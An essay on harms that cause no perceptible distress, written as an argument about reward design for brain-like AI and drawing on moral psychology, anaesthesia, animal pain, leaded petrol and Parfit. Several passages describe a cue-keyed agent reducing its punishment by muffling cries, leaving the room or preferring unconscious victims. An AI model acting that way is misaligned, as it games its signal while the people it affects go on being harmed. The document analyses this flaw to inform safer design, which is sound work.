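# Harms without visible distress: what an AI drive triggered by signs of suffering would miss

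## How a drive triggered by signs of distress works

A distress cue is a perceptible sign of suffering or fear in another being, such as a frightened face, a cry or a written complaint. According to one family of theories in moral psychology, people avoid hurting each other largely because they find such cues innately unpleasant and learn to avoid the acts that produce them. Some AI researchers would like to give artificial agents a similar drive. But much harm produces no cue, or none that the person or machine causing it can perceive.

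Suppose a nursing home robot grips a man badly while lifting him out of bed and wrenches his shoulder. He cries out, and it stops. The next morning it wrenches another man's shoulder in the same way but continues the lift, because a stroke has left him unable to cry out and his face barely moves. The injuries are equally bad, but the robot stopped only for the first because its designers gave it a reason to avoid cries.

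### Rewards, drives and detectors

Reward is the signal that training pushes a learning system to increase, and punishment is negative reward. A drive is a built-in source of reward or punishment, present before any learning. Hunger is one example. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025), Steven Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that responds to undernourishment by producing hunger and rewarding the cortex for getting food.

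Every drive needs a detector, which turns raw input (light, sound, body chemistry, text) into the quantity that triggers the drive. A cue-keyed drive is a built-in source of reward or punishment that is triggered when its detector registers a particular kind of cue. The detector can be much cruder than the purpose the drive serves. Baby geese, another of Byrnes's examples, fix on a salient object that they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and follow it from then on. In nature the object is almost always their mother, but without her they will fix on a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple image processor in the bird's brain flags anything roughly mother-like. He says he has not read enough of the literature to know whether that is right, but the boots and boxes suggest that the detector, whatever it is, is not very selective.

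Learning then builds on the drive. A toddler who pulls one playmate's hair and makes her cry may learn to hesitate before pulling anyone's hair. This spread of a learned response from the cases in training to other cases is called generalisation. How far it spreads matters a great deal for harms without cues.

### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

The best-known proposal for such a drive in humans is the violence inhibition mechanism, which the psychologist James Blair put forward in 1995. Blair took the idea from ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions. In *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961) wrote that fights within a species almost never end in death. He retold Konrad Lorenz's description of fights between wolves or dogs, in which the losing animal turns its head away and exposes its throat, and its rival immediately stops attacking. A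 young rail (a marsh bird) attacked by an adult presents the back of its head, the most sensitive part of its body, and the adult stops pecking.

Later research has cast doubt on some of these stories. Reddon, Ruberto and Reader (2021), in *Submission signals in animal groups*, point out that an animal on its back may be preparing to counterattack, and that a house mouse that rolls over is just as likely to be bitten as before. In Norway rats, though, the same posture does hold off the attacker. The evidence that submission signals reduce aggression also looks solid in less famous animals. When a veiled chameleon abruptly darkens its skin, its opponent's aggression drops quickly.

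Blair proposed that humans have a similar mechanism, with sad and fearful expressions serving as the submission signal. But a chameleon that darkens is submitting and may not be suffering, while a crying child may be suffering without submitting. The animal evidence shows that a signal from a victim can halt an attack, but not that human sadness and fear work through the same mechanism.

*Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) restates how the mechanism was supposed to work. When a person perceives someone else's sad or fearful expression, the observer's autonomic nervous system (which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating) becomes more active, attention increases, and a threat response in the brainstem switches on. This response usually makes the observer freeze, which would stop an attack in progress. The experience is also unpleasant,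 so through conditioning, the thought of the act that caused the distress becomes unpleasant too.

On Blair's original account, a distress cue triggers the mechanism by itself, without any information about whether violence is going on, so a sad face on a cinema screen should trigger it too. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that earthquakes also produce terrified faces, and people call earthquakes bad but don't call them wrong. An aversion to distress therefore covers far more than wrongdoing. Blair and colleagues accept the point and add a second ingredient, the perceiver's understanding of what the person who did the harm intended. They also describe the 1995 model as an early attempt and replace it with a broader one, the integrated emotion systems model, in which the amygdala, a brain structure important for emotional learning, links actions to the distress or happiness that follows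 them. In this model, the victim's distress cue still starts the learning.

In *Electrophysiological study of the Violence Inhibition Mechanism*, Fido, Santo and colleagues divided the mechanism by which distress cues are thought to stop people from acting into two stages, perceiving the distress and stopping the movement, and tried to measure each. They had 54 psychology students begin moving a finger from one key to another whenever an angry face appeared, and pull it back if the next face was sad or fearful. The students stopped on about 77% of trials with sad faces and 65% with fearful ones. Those who rated themselves as more physically aggressive tended to show a weaker electrical brain response of a kind researchers link to stopping a movement (correlations of −0.58 for sad faces and −0.54 for fearful ones).

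That fits Blair's account but is only weak evidence for it. The students stopped because the experimenters had told them to. Every stop signal was a distressed face, so the experiment can't show that distress halts an action any better than a smile or a red square would. Self-rated aggression also didn't reliably predict how well the students stopped. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a review, cites a study closer to Blair's claim, in which cues such as a sad face ended children's aggression.

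Distress cues also seem to shape what people count as a moral matter. Blair and colleagues describe an experiment by Judith Smetana that used a made-up word for an unknown act. Participants treated "dool" as a moral offence when they heard that X had "done dool" and made Y cry, but as a breach of convention, like talking in class, when they heard that X had done dool and the teacher had told him off. Crying itself may trigger the moral judgement, or it may just be good evidence that somebody got hurt, in which case other evidence might have worked equally well.

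Blair was mainly interested in psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by antisocial behaviour and a lack of remorse and concern for others. He traced it to a fault in this mechanism, partly because psychopaths can be good at working out what other people think while showing no bodily arousal when those people are distressed, as Blair and Morton (1995) reported in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*.

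### Why a cue stands in for the harm

If the drive evolved to prevent harm, it still needed a trigger that the senses could detect, such as a face or a cry, because no sense organ detects harm itself. A broken rib, a slow poisoning and a stolen inheritance all leave somebody worse off, but they share no feature that an eye or an ear could pick up, and it takes a fair amount of knowledge to recognize the harm.

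Byrnes states the difficulty more precisely as the symbol grounding problem. People think about harm using concepts their brains learn during their lifetimes from patterns in what they see and hear. The genome contains no information about which neurons will carry those concepts, so it cannot simply wire them to a punishment circuit. But it can plausibly build a rough detector for something that looks or sounds much the same in every generation, such as a scream.

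Sufferers often gain from being noticed, which helps a drive triggered by signs of distress to work. According to *The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying*, researchers broadly agree that crying is a social signal that draws comfort or support from others. Human ancestors may once have hidden their vulnerability. *On the nature of grief* describes a shift towards displaying it that began some millions of years ago. The paper connects this shift with shared childcare, since showing distress became safe once adults outside the family reliably helped distressed infants. The cue can also be chemical. According to *Pain*, a review of how animals express and respond to pain, ants that rescue nestmates injured in raids on termites do so in response to pheromones.

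The animal that responds to a signal can gain too, even when it is the attacker. According to Reddon and colleagues, an animal that accepts a submission signal spends less time and energy on the fight and avoids the risk that the weaker animal unexpectedly wins. In male crayfish, pairs in which the loser signals submission fight less overall, with less strain on both, and the loser is less likely to die. Because both sides gain, selection can improve both the signal and the response to it. Brown trout that submit in cloudy water darken more than those in clear water, presumably so that their opponents can still see the signal.

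This explanation suggests that the drive would work best at close range, between creatures that can read each other, and less well for harms without cues. That is an inference from the account of Reddon and colleagues, not something they claim. An attacker benefits from heeding a nearby opponent who can hit back, but gains no such benefit from sparing a distant stranger. Because members of a group have some stake in each other's survival, selection might also have favoured sparing a companion who suffers in silence, but only if there was some other cue to detect.

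### The simplest version, written out

The barest form of such a drive is a single line:

*r* = −*w* × *D*(*x*)

Here *r* is the reward from the drive, *x* is what the agent currently sees, hears or reads, *D*(*x*) is the output of the distress detector (zero or more), and *w* is a positive weight that sets how strongly the agent is punished for a given cue. The formula does not include *H*, the harm that the agent's act causes, whether immediately or later. A miss is any case in which *H* is above zero and *D*(*x*) is zero.

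Suppose the nursing home robot earns a reward of 3 for completing a lift and 0 for stopping, *w* is 2, and the first man's cry gives a detector reading of 5. Carrying on is worth 3 − (2 × 5) = −7, so the robot does better to stop. With the silent man the reading is 0, so carrying on is worth 3 and the robot finishes the lift. If a designer raised *w* to 2,000, the robot would be extremely careful with anyone who cries out, but it would treat the silent man exactly as before, because 2,000 × 0 is still 0.

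The formula also gives a high reading when an actor weeps on stage, though no one is being harmed. And an agent can lower the reading without reducing any harm, by muffling the cry or leaving the room. People do something similar. Byrnes mentions that someone who shares another's misery may feel moved to help, or may shut the other person out, as happens in compassion fatigue.

### Five links between a harm and the agent's response

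For the drive to do its job, five things have to hold:

1. Harm. The injury has already happened, to somebody who exists.
2. Felt distress. The victim feels it.
3. Outward expression. The feeling shows in the victim's face, voice, movements or words.
4. Reception. The cue reaches the agent, and the detector recognises it.
5. Connection with the act. The agent links the cue to what it did itself.

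The chain can break at any of these points, even with the victim in plain view. A patient under anaesthetic feels nothing while the surgeon cuts the wrong nerve, a stoic patient feels the pain but doesn't show it, and an injured fish may show its state in ways that a detector tuned to human faces cannot register. The chain can also break when the victim is elsewhere, perhaps crying in another country, or when there is no victim yet, because the injury is twenty years off or is so far only a risk spread over a million people.

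The fifth link differs slightly from the rest. If the cry arrives a week late, while the agent is doing something harmless, the detector still fires, so by the strict definition there is no miss. But the drive punishes the harmless act, and the agent learns nothing useful about the act that did the damage. A harm counts as unsignalled when it produces no distress cue that the agent can perceive at the time it acts or learns.

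### Why AI researchers care

Byrnes works on the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI: a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by algorithms like the brain's, with a reward function that its programmers write. Somebody would have to decide what goes into that function. One way forward, he proposes, is to reverse-engineer human social instincts, the innate reactions behind much of people's social behaviour and moral intuition, and to use what turns up. He doesn't want to copy all of it. Human social instincts run from kind to cruel and include envy and pleasure at a rival's suffering. An aversion to other people's distress is an obvious thing to keep, and the designers would then inherit the question of what it fails to cover. (The circuit that Byrnes himself has in mind is more elaborate than the formula above, since it also draws on what the agent infers about another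 person's feelings.)

Opinions differ on whether the gap between the harms that trigger the drive and those that show no distress would close without further work. One view is that learning would close it, because an agent that first comes to dislike causing visible distress will generalise that dislike to similar acts whose victims give no sign. Another is that the gap was never as wide as a description of the drive suggests, because concern responds to what has happened to a person. On this view, an onlooker can gather what happened from what Decety et al. (2011) call situational cues, or from a bare report such as "Adam just lost his house", an example from Blair (2005), *Responding to the emotions of others*. A third view is that the gap is real and feeling will not close it, so protecting silent, distant and future victims requires counting and rules.

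## Victims who are present but show no distress

In 2013, 472 nurses at a hospital in Seoul read about a patient recovering from surgery who smiled while rating the pain 8 out of 10, and another who gave the same rating but grimaced. The nurses said how bad they thought each patient's pain was, what number they would record and how much morphine they would give. Park and Lee (2020), in *Differences in nurses’ perceptions of self-reported pain and the administered morphine dose*, report that 62% of the nurses put the grimacing patient's pain at 8, but only 37% did so for the smiling patient. They also report that 22% would have given the smiling patient no morphine, compared with 17% for the grimacing patient.

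These were answers on paper, and the patients differed in more than their faces, since one had surgical pain and the other had cancer. The paper's averages are also higher than its counts of answers imply, so the counts are the better guide. Still, the smiling patient had complained, and many nurses seem to have given the face more weight than the complaint. They did better on the chart, where 63% wrote down 8 for the smiling patient and 70% for the grimacing one, presumably because nurses learn to record whatever number the patient gives.

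### How far observers underestimate pain

*Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) describes two ways an observer can misjudge pain. One is bias, which here means underestimating everyone's pain, and the other is poor sensitivity, which means failing to tell severe pain from mild pain. Bias is easier to fix in a machine. If a detector reads every pain at half its true strength, the designer can double the weight *w* to get the right punishment. But no weight can correct a detector whose reading hardly changes as the pain gets worse.

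Observers can underestimate pain, and clinicians' ratings may only weakly track what patients report. In one experiment, observers watched videos showing only the faces of people with shoulder pain as they did exercises that hurt, and rated the pain 50 to 80% lower than the patients did. In a 1983 study that Prkachin and colleagues describe, nurses also knew about their patients' conditions, but their ratings still correlated only weakly with the patients' own (0.38). In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, which covers 279 patients, the doctor's rating rose by just 0.3 points for each extra point the patient reported. On average, a patient who reported 9 was rated only about two points higher than one who reported 2.

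Mild pain is easy to miss. In *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*, most people who rated their pain below 30 on a visual scale looked pain-free to the observers. People miss worse pain too. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, 33% of the intensive care patients who could report their pain rated it at 4 or more out of 10, but only 18% of their nurses gave a rating that high.

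Burns are a partial exception. Nurses who treat burn patients overestimate pain about as often as they underestimate it, perhaps because an open burn is evidence of injury whatever the patient's expression. But one study that Prkachin and colleagues review found that more experienced nurses tended to underestimate pain, while less experienced nurses tended to overestimate it. Long exposure may dull the response to other people's pain, although the experienced nurses may also have been comparing their patients' burns with worse ones they had seen.

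The usual alternative to reading a patient's face is to ask them to rate their pain. Researchers disagree about whether that rating should count as the truth. If patients exaggerate, clinicians who rate their pain lower are partly right, which would excuse some of the bias but does less to explain why patients' and clinicians' ratings correlate so weakly. Patients also understate their pain, so a rating helps with those who show little distress only if they don't underreport it too. *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* describes some participants who said they gave low numbers because they believed they could tolerate more than other people, and one who did so because "the doctor knows more than I do".

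### Newborns in surgery

Newborns can't rate their pain. Into the 1980s, doctors commonly operated on them with little or no anaesthetic, especially if they were premature. Many received a muscle relaxant, which keeps a patient still and silent without dulling pain.

*Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988), a review first published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987, describes the beliefs behind the practice. Early studies had concluded that a newborn's reaction to a painful stimulus didn't involve the cortex. Doctors doubted that newborns could interpret pain as adults do, because newborns were unlikely to remember it. Some also argued that a high pain threshold would protect a baby during birth.

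The relaxant explains why babies were silent in the operating theatre, but not why the belief survived outside it, where newborns can move and give plenty of signs. When researchers pricked the legs of 124 healthy full-term babies, the babies drew in their limbs and grimaced, cried or did both. Trained listeners can reliably tell a pain cry from a cry of hunger or fear. Doctors saw and heard these signs, but many took them for reflexes. Reception had therefore failed even before the relaxant cut off expression. A better detector of cries would not have helped much, because the doctors already heard the cries and discounted them because of their theory.

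Evidence from blood tests was harder to dismiss. During surgery under minimal anaesthesia, babies released stress hormones and broke down their stores of fat and carbohydrate. These responses were three to five times as large as those of adults, but shorter. In randomised trials, the anaesthetic halothane reduced the responses in full-term babies, and a low dose of the opioid fentanyl eliminated them in premature babies. Babies who received potent anaesthetics were also more stable during surgery and had fewer complications afterwards. Circumcision also changed babies' behaviour. Sleeping and waking patterns changed for more than 22 hours in 90% of circumcised babies, compared with 16% of the others, and a local anaesthetic prevented such changes.

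A hormone level doesn't prove that a baby suffers. Anand and Hickey accept this, and distinguish pain, which is an experience, from nociception, the nervous system's response to damaging stimuli. They argue that nociception matters whatever anyone believes about consciousness in newborns. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* explains that the metabolic losses could themselves slow a baby's recovery. A doctor could therefore have had good reason to use anaesthetic without first deciding whether the baby felt anything.

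### Patients awake under anaesthesia

Adults can end up in the same position. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) reports that anaesthetists use muscle relaxants in 62% of general anaesthetics, mostly to make it easier to insert a breathing tube and position the body. If the anaesthetic is too weak or wears off before the relaxant does, the patient wakes up unable to speak, move or grimace.

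*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) reports that in a large British audit, accidental awareness occurred in about 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without. Only patients given a relaxant, which removed the signs of distress by paralysing them, suffered psychological trauma afterwards. They found the paralysis more distressing than the pain. Pain was familiar to them, but being unable to move was new and felt like entombment.

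Those rates probably miss most episodes, because patients often forget them. To detect awareness as it happens, researchers use the isolated forearm technique. They inflate a cuff around one arm before injecting the relaxant, so that hand can still move. Then they ask the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze twice if there is pain.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 anaesthetised patients (4.6%) squeezed a hand on command shortly after the breathing tube went in, and 5 of the 12 signalled pain. None of those questioned afterwards remembered anything from the operation. Half of the 12 showed signs of bodily arousal, compared with 2.4% of the other patients, so a monitor that relied on arousal would have detected only about half of the 12.

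Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, repeated the test with 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 of them (11%) responded. Some squeezes might have been twitches, so the researchers also spoke nonsense to the patients. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse, which suggests that some squeezes were accidental, but probably not most. Nearly half of the responders indicated pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). None of them remembered the commands, although one patient in the study clearly recalled the surgery. An agent that learned only from complaints after the operation would rarely learn of this kind of harm.

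Patients in these studies seldom signal with the free hand unless somebody asks them to squeeze, and Pandit points out that the technique has always depended on asking. An agent waiting for a distress cue would miss these patients even though they can move a hand. Pandit also urges caution about what the squeezes mean. Patients who have had no relaxant may jerk or grimace under light anaesthesia, but there is no report of one obeying a spoken command. He suggests that partial paralysis itself rouses the brain, in which case we can't use the forearm results to estimate how many unparalysed patients are aware.

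Under British guidance, if a patient moves during surgery, the anaesthetist should first deepen the anaesthesia or pain relief, not just give more muscle relaxant. Relaxant can stop the movement without changing what the patient feels. It would still satisfy the simple drive in the formula just as well, because it removes the sign of distress, as muffling a cry does.

Electronic monitors may not reliably replace the missing signs. Many estimate awareness from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, but this recording also picks up electrical signals from muscles. Halder and colleagues analysed recordings from six volunteers who were awake, then awake but paralysed, then sedated and paralysed. Most measures distinguished ordinary wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly. But one popular measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, classed every segment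 from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. The strength of alpha waves, a slower rhythm, misclassified only 7% of these segments. However, the margin of error is wide with six volunteers, and some anaesthetics affect alpha waves differently.

Commercial monitors have a similar weakness. In 17 of 19 trials in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, the main reading fell to a level that suggests anaesthesia. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, 42% of readings on the consciousness index during paralysis were that low. These devices partly depend on muscle activity, as a face does, so they are least reliable in paralysed patients, who need them most. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, looked instead for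 EEG signs that a person is trying to move, which would suit a patient who is trying to signal and can't.

### Awareness behind an unresponsive body

A brain injury can leave a person unable to express themselves for years. Doctors test such patients at the bedside by asking them to follow simple commands, and a patient who never does may seem to have no awareness.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) asked patients to follow commands in thought, such as imagining a game of tennis, and looked for the matching brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), EEG or both. Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG, including 28 of the 140 whom doctors had classed as comatose or vegetative.

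The tests miss many people. Among 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) produced a detectable response on the brain tests, perhaps because imagining something for minutes takes memory and persistence. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about any one patient. Researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center are developing tests that don't depend on understanding language, an ability some injured patients have lost.

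Bodien and colleagues studied people who had survived and reached a specialist centre, so their 25% figure is not an estimate for unresponsive patients in general. The rate also ranged from 2% to 45% between sites. The tests measure whether a patient can follow an instruction, not whether the patient hurts. But a person who can imagine playing tennis when asked can plausibly suffer from rough handling, and a nurse who talks over the bed as if nobody were there may harm the patient without knowing it.

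### People who feel nothing at the time

A better instrument could in principle find the distress of a paralysed patient or a stoic. The anaesthetised patient whose surgeon cuts the wrong nerve has no distress to find, so even a perfect detector of suffering would read zero. (People born unable to feel pain are in a similar position with a broken ankle, though they can see the damage and say so.)

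A patient who feels pain but can't show it looks the same as one who feels nothing while a nerve is being damaged, but the remedies differ. The first needs an observer who can detect the pain, or enough anaesthetic to remove it. More anaesthetic does nothing to protect the second patient's nerve. An agent that responded only to suffering, even if it detected suffering perfectly, would have no reason to be careful with a patient once the anaesthetic took hold, and might even prefer its victims unconscious.

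Patients under anesthesia can't show distress, so hospitals check for harm directly. Surgical teams count sponges and instruments before they close a wound, and in some operations they stimulate a nerve electrically to see whether the muscle still responds. After the operation, staff check whether the patient can move and feel normally. These checks don't depend on anyone being in distress, but somebody had to know in advance which injuries to look for.

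Most such patients find out later, and some then complain. Other victims never find out, as when someone assaults an unconscious person without waking them or leaving a mark. Most people would call this a serious wrong, though those who think harm consists only of bad experiences may deny that it harms the victim. A drive triggered by signs of distress would give an AI no reason to refrain from it.

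### Animals whose signals people cannot read

People tend to discount others' pain, but according to the review *A child in pain*, they do so less when they share the sufferer's gender, age or ethnicity, or are a friend or relative. Other species resemble us less, so people are more likely to discount their pain.

Human crying draws help, but a prey animal that limps or cries out may draw an attack. Biologists often use this to explain why rabbits, sheep and rodents show so little when they are hurt. Even so, their faces do change. In 2010, researchers in Canada published the Mouse Grimace Scale, which observers use to score photographs of mice for narrowed eyes, a bulging nose and cheeks, and changes in the ears and whiskers. Researchers have since made similar scales for rats, rabbits, horses, cats and sheep. People had missed the pain of mice partly because they hadn't learned to read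 these facial changes.

Grimace scales have limits, partly because a drowsy mouse also narrows its eyes. Some of the same Canadian researchers reported in 2014 that mice grimaced less when a man was nearby, apparently because his smell caused stress that dulled the pain. An animal with a blank face may therefore be hiding its pain or temporarily feeling less of it.

Fish, crustaceans and insects have no mobile face to score, so researchers look at what the animal does. They ask whether it guards a wound, whether a painkiller changes its behaviour, and whether it will put up with damage to get something it wants. A reflex alone shouldn't respond to bargains of that sort. The evidence, and the amount of disagreement about it, varies by group:

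- Mammals and birds. Few scientists now doubt that they can suffer. The open questions are mostly about how much pain an animal is in at a given moment.
- Fish. Trout with acid injected into their lips rub them on gravel and take longer to start eating again, and morphine reduces the effect. The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that fish can't feel pain because they lack the cortex that produces it in humans. His critics reply that birds lack a layered cortex like ours too, and that other brain structures may do the same job.
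- Crabs, lobsters and their relatives. Hermit crabs that receive an electric shock inside their shells are quicker to abandon a type of shell they like less. That looks like weighing a cost, although sceptics think a simpler mechanism could produce it. British law has recognised these animals as sentient since 2022, along with octopuses and squid.
- Insects. Bumblebees will feed at a painfully hot spot if the sugar there is good enough. But a locust may go on eating while a mantis eats it, which is hard to square with pain as people know it. The case for sentience is weakest here, and the numbers of animals are by far the largest.

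The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement by a group of scientists and philosophers, says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. It claims only a realistic possibility of consciousness in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including crustaceans and insects. Whether fish and invertebrates are conscious is still disputed.

Nobody can yet say for certain whether a boiling lobster feels a great deal and expresses it in ways that people can't read, or feels nothing, like a patient under deep anaesthesia.

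| Victim | Where the chain breaks | What stands in for the missing sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stoic or smiling patient | Outward expression, and often reception | The patient's own pain score, which may be too low |
| Newborn in surgery | Reception, when doctors take cries for reflexes; outward expression, once a relaxant takes effect | Stress hormones, heart rate, and later sleep and behaviour |
| Patient awake but paralysed under anaesthesia | Outward expression | Spoken commands to an unparalysed hand; EEG monitors, many of them unreliable during paralysis |
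| Aware patient with a brain injury and no visible response | Outward expression | Mental tasks during fMRI or EEG, which miss many aware patients |
| Unconscious patient injured during surgery | Felt distress | Instrument counts, nerve tests and examination afterwards |
| Mouse, rabbit or sheep | Outward expression, which is faint, and reception | Grimace scales |
| Fish, crab or insect | Reception, or felt distress if the animal feels nothing | Experiments with painkillers, wound-guarding and trade-offs |

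## Victims who are out of sight, spread out or not yet born

A patient who lies awake and paralysed on an operating table is in the room, so a better instrument might detect the pain. An American filling up his car in 1968 couldn't see the people his petrol would harm. The lead in it left through the exhaust, children breathed it in or swallowed it with dust, and many of them grew up slightly less intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Nobody cried out at the filling station, and the children showed no distress about the lead later because they didn't know they had lost anything.

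### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 and was the main source of lead in Americans' blood from the 1940s until the late 1980s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824,097,690 IQ points to lead exposure in early childhood, an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

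The researchers estimated those losses rather than measuring them in each person. They had blood samples from 11,616 young children, the earliest from 1976, and worked out lead levels for previous decades from petrol consumption. They then divided the population into seven bands of exposure, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research had linked to that much lead, and added up the results. The nine-digit total is far less exact than it looks, and it includes lead from paint and pipes. But even half that total would be over 400 million IQ points, and hardly anyone noticed the loss as it happened.

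Most of the children weren't visibly ill. Abdominal pain, clumsiness and headaches typically appear at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood or more, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children in New York counties*. Even among children born between 1966 and 1975, only about 7% had more than 30 micrograms per decilitre.

A child who scores 97 on an IQ test but would have scored 103 without lead exposure can't tell that she has lost anything, because she has never been any different. Her parents can't tell either, since 97 is an ordinary score. In the late 1970s, comparing her with her classmates wouldn't have helped much, because lead had harmed nearly all of them too. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, well above the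 3.5 at which American doctors now intervene.

The damage shows up only in large numbers. Suppose the 20.8 million people born between 1966 and 1970 would have had an average IQ of 100, with the usual spread (a standard deviation of 15 points). About 2.3% of them would score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. If everyone loses 5.9 points, the share rises to 5.4%, which is about 650,000 more people. Nobody could go through the 1.1 million people now below the line and pick out the ones whom lead had put there. (Real losses varied from child to child, so this is only an illustration.)

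Meanwhile, other children were obviously ill. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors mostly saw lead poisoning in children who had eaten old paint, and X-rays sometimes showed the chips in a child's abdomen. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, many public health specialists were sceptical about limiting lead in petrol and feared it would draw money and attention away from paint. They had some reason for this, because paint could kill a child and the evidence about lower levels of lead was still weak. That evidence became much stronger in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues studied children with no sign of poisoning and found that those with more lead in their teeth tended to have lower IQ scores and behave worse at school.

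A blood test can detect lead in a child who seems well, but somebody has to choose the level that counts as a concern. In the 1970s, US health officials used 60 micrograms, and nearly every child in the worst-hit generation would have been below it. The present figure is 3.5, but *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* explains that officials set it at the level that 97.5% of young American children fall below, not at the level where harm begins. There may be no level below which lead is harmless. In a study of over 4,000 children that *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes, each extra unit of lead was associated with a larger loss in reading scores among children with lower lead levels.

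Every time the driver fills the tank, for decades, the drive in the earlier formula gives −*w* × 0. Distress may appear eventually. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports a follow-up by the same researchers, who think that people born between 1965 and 1980 suffered the greatest losses in mental health. But an unhappy fifty-year-old shows no sign that lead contributed, and by then the driver may be dead. In an account from Duke University, Aaron Reuben contrasts lead with an injury that heals, a shoulder muscle torn in a car crash. The torn muscle also hurts at once, so the nursing home robot could learn from it.

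In a 2011 book, the literary scholar Rob Nixon used the term "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as pollution and climate change. People seldom think of it as violence because nobody strikes a blow. Nixon worried that such harm gets little public attention, especially when its victims are poor. A writer or campaigner can increase that attention by making the damage vivid, but a drive triggered by signs of suffering would have nothing to respond to at any stage.

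### A thousand harmless torturers

Researchers often describe a chemical's effect on children as "clinically insignificant". Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that this is a judgement about one child, and that a mild loss can be a heavy burden on a population if it is common enough. The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case of this, in which no act makes a noticeable difference to anyone.

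Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers who have one victim each. The victims start the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

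If a thousand presses raise each victim's pain from 2 to 9 on a ten-point scale, each press adds 0.007 points per victim. A detector that ignores changes smaller than half a point registers none of the presses, so the drive triggers no punishment. But across 1,000 victims, each press adds 7 points of pain, as much as each torturer used to inflict on one person.

The detector could instead respond to the level of pain rather than to recent changes in it. It would then register the screaming, but a torturer would suffer the same punishment whether or not he pressed the button, so he would have a reason to leave the room but none to hold back. If the reading goes up in whole points, seven of the thousand presses will each raise it by one. The detector would attribute the whole increase to those seven torturers, and the other 993 would wrongly learn that the button is harmless.

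A more sensitive detector of facial expressions wouldn't solve the problem either, because a victim who can't notice the change may show nothing in his face. There may be nothing to detect at all, since philosophers disagree about whether a pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to notice.

Parfit argues that it can, using an example in which people help rather than harm. A thousand wounded, desperately thirsty men lie in the desert. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will serve the men equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Suppose that an unnoticeable amount of water can't relieve a man's thirst at all. Then, once a hundred people have poured, none of the remaining nine hundred pints does anything for the men. A man who drinks a whole pint would therefore be no better off than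 a man who drinks a tenth of one, which is absurd.

Parfit escapes the absurdity by giving up the assumption that pain can't change unnoticed. He thinks a pain is worse if the person minds it more, and since people make small mistakes about their own experiences in other ways, they could mind a pain slightly more without realising it. Someone who keeps the assumption must instead say that many steps, none of which makes the pain any worse, can add up to a much worse pain, and must then admit that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts. So on either view, it isn't a good defence to say that nobody could notice the effect of a single press.

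It is less clear what each torturer does wrong. Parfit tests this by imagining that only one comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would have caused, and he presses his button once. If pressing is wrong because of what it adds to the victims' suffering, he does as much wrong as before. If it is wrong because it makes him part of a group that tortures people, he may be doing nothing wrong today. Parfit was inclined to condemn him, but knew many people who weren't, so he preferred to rest his case on what the group does together. An artificial agent could not tell from a victim's face how much pain its own press adds, which it would need to know on the first view, or what everyone else is doing, which it would need to know on the second.

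Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles such cases better than Parfit's framework does. A risk assessor can start with the total harm and divide it among the acts that caused it. If a thousand presses raise a victim's pain by 7 points, each press accounts for an average of 0.007 points, whether or not anybody notices it. The approach suits leaded petrol because researchers can estimate the total loss even though they can't say how much each child lost. It is less useful for deciding whether the lone torturer acts wrongly.

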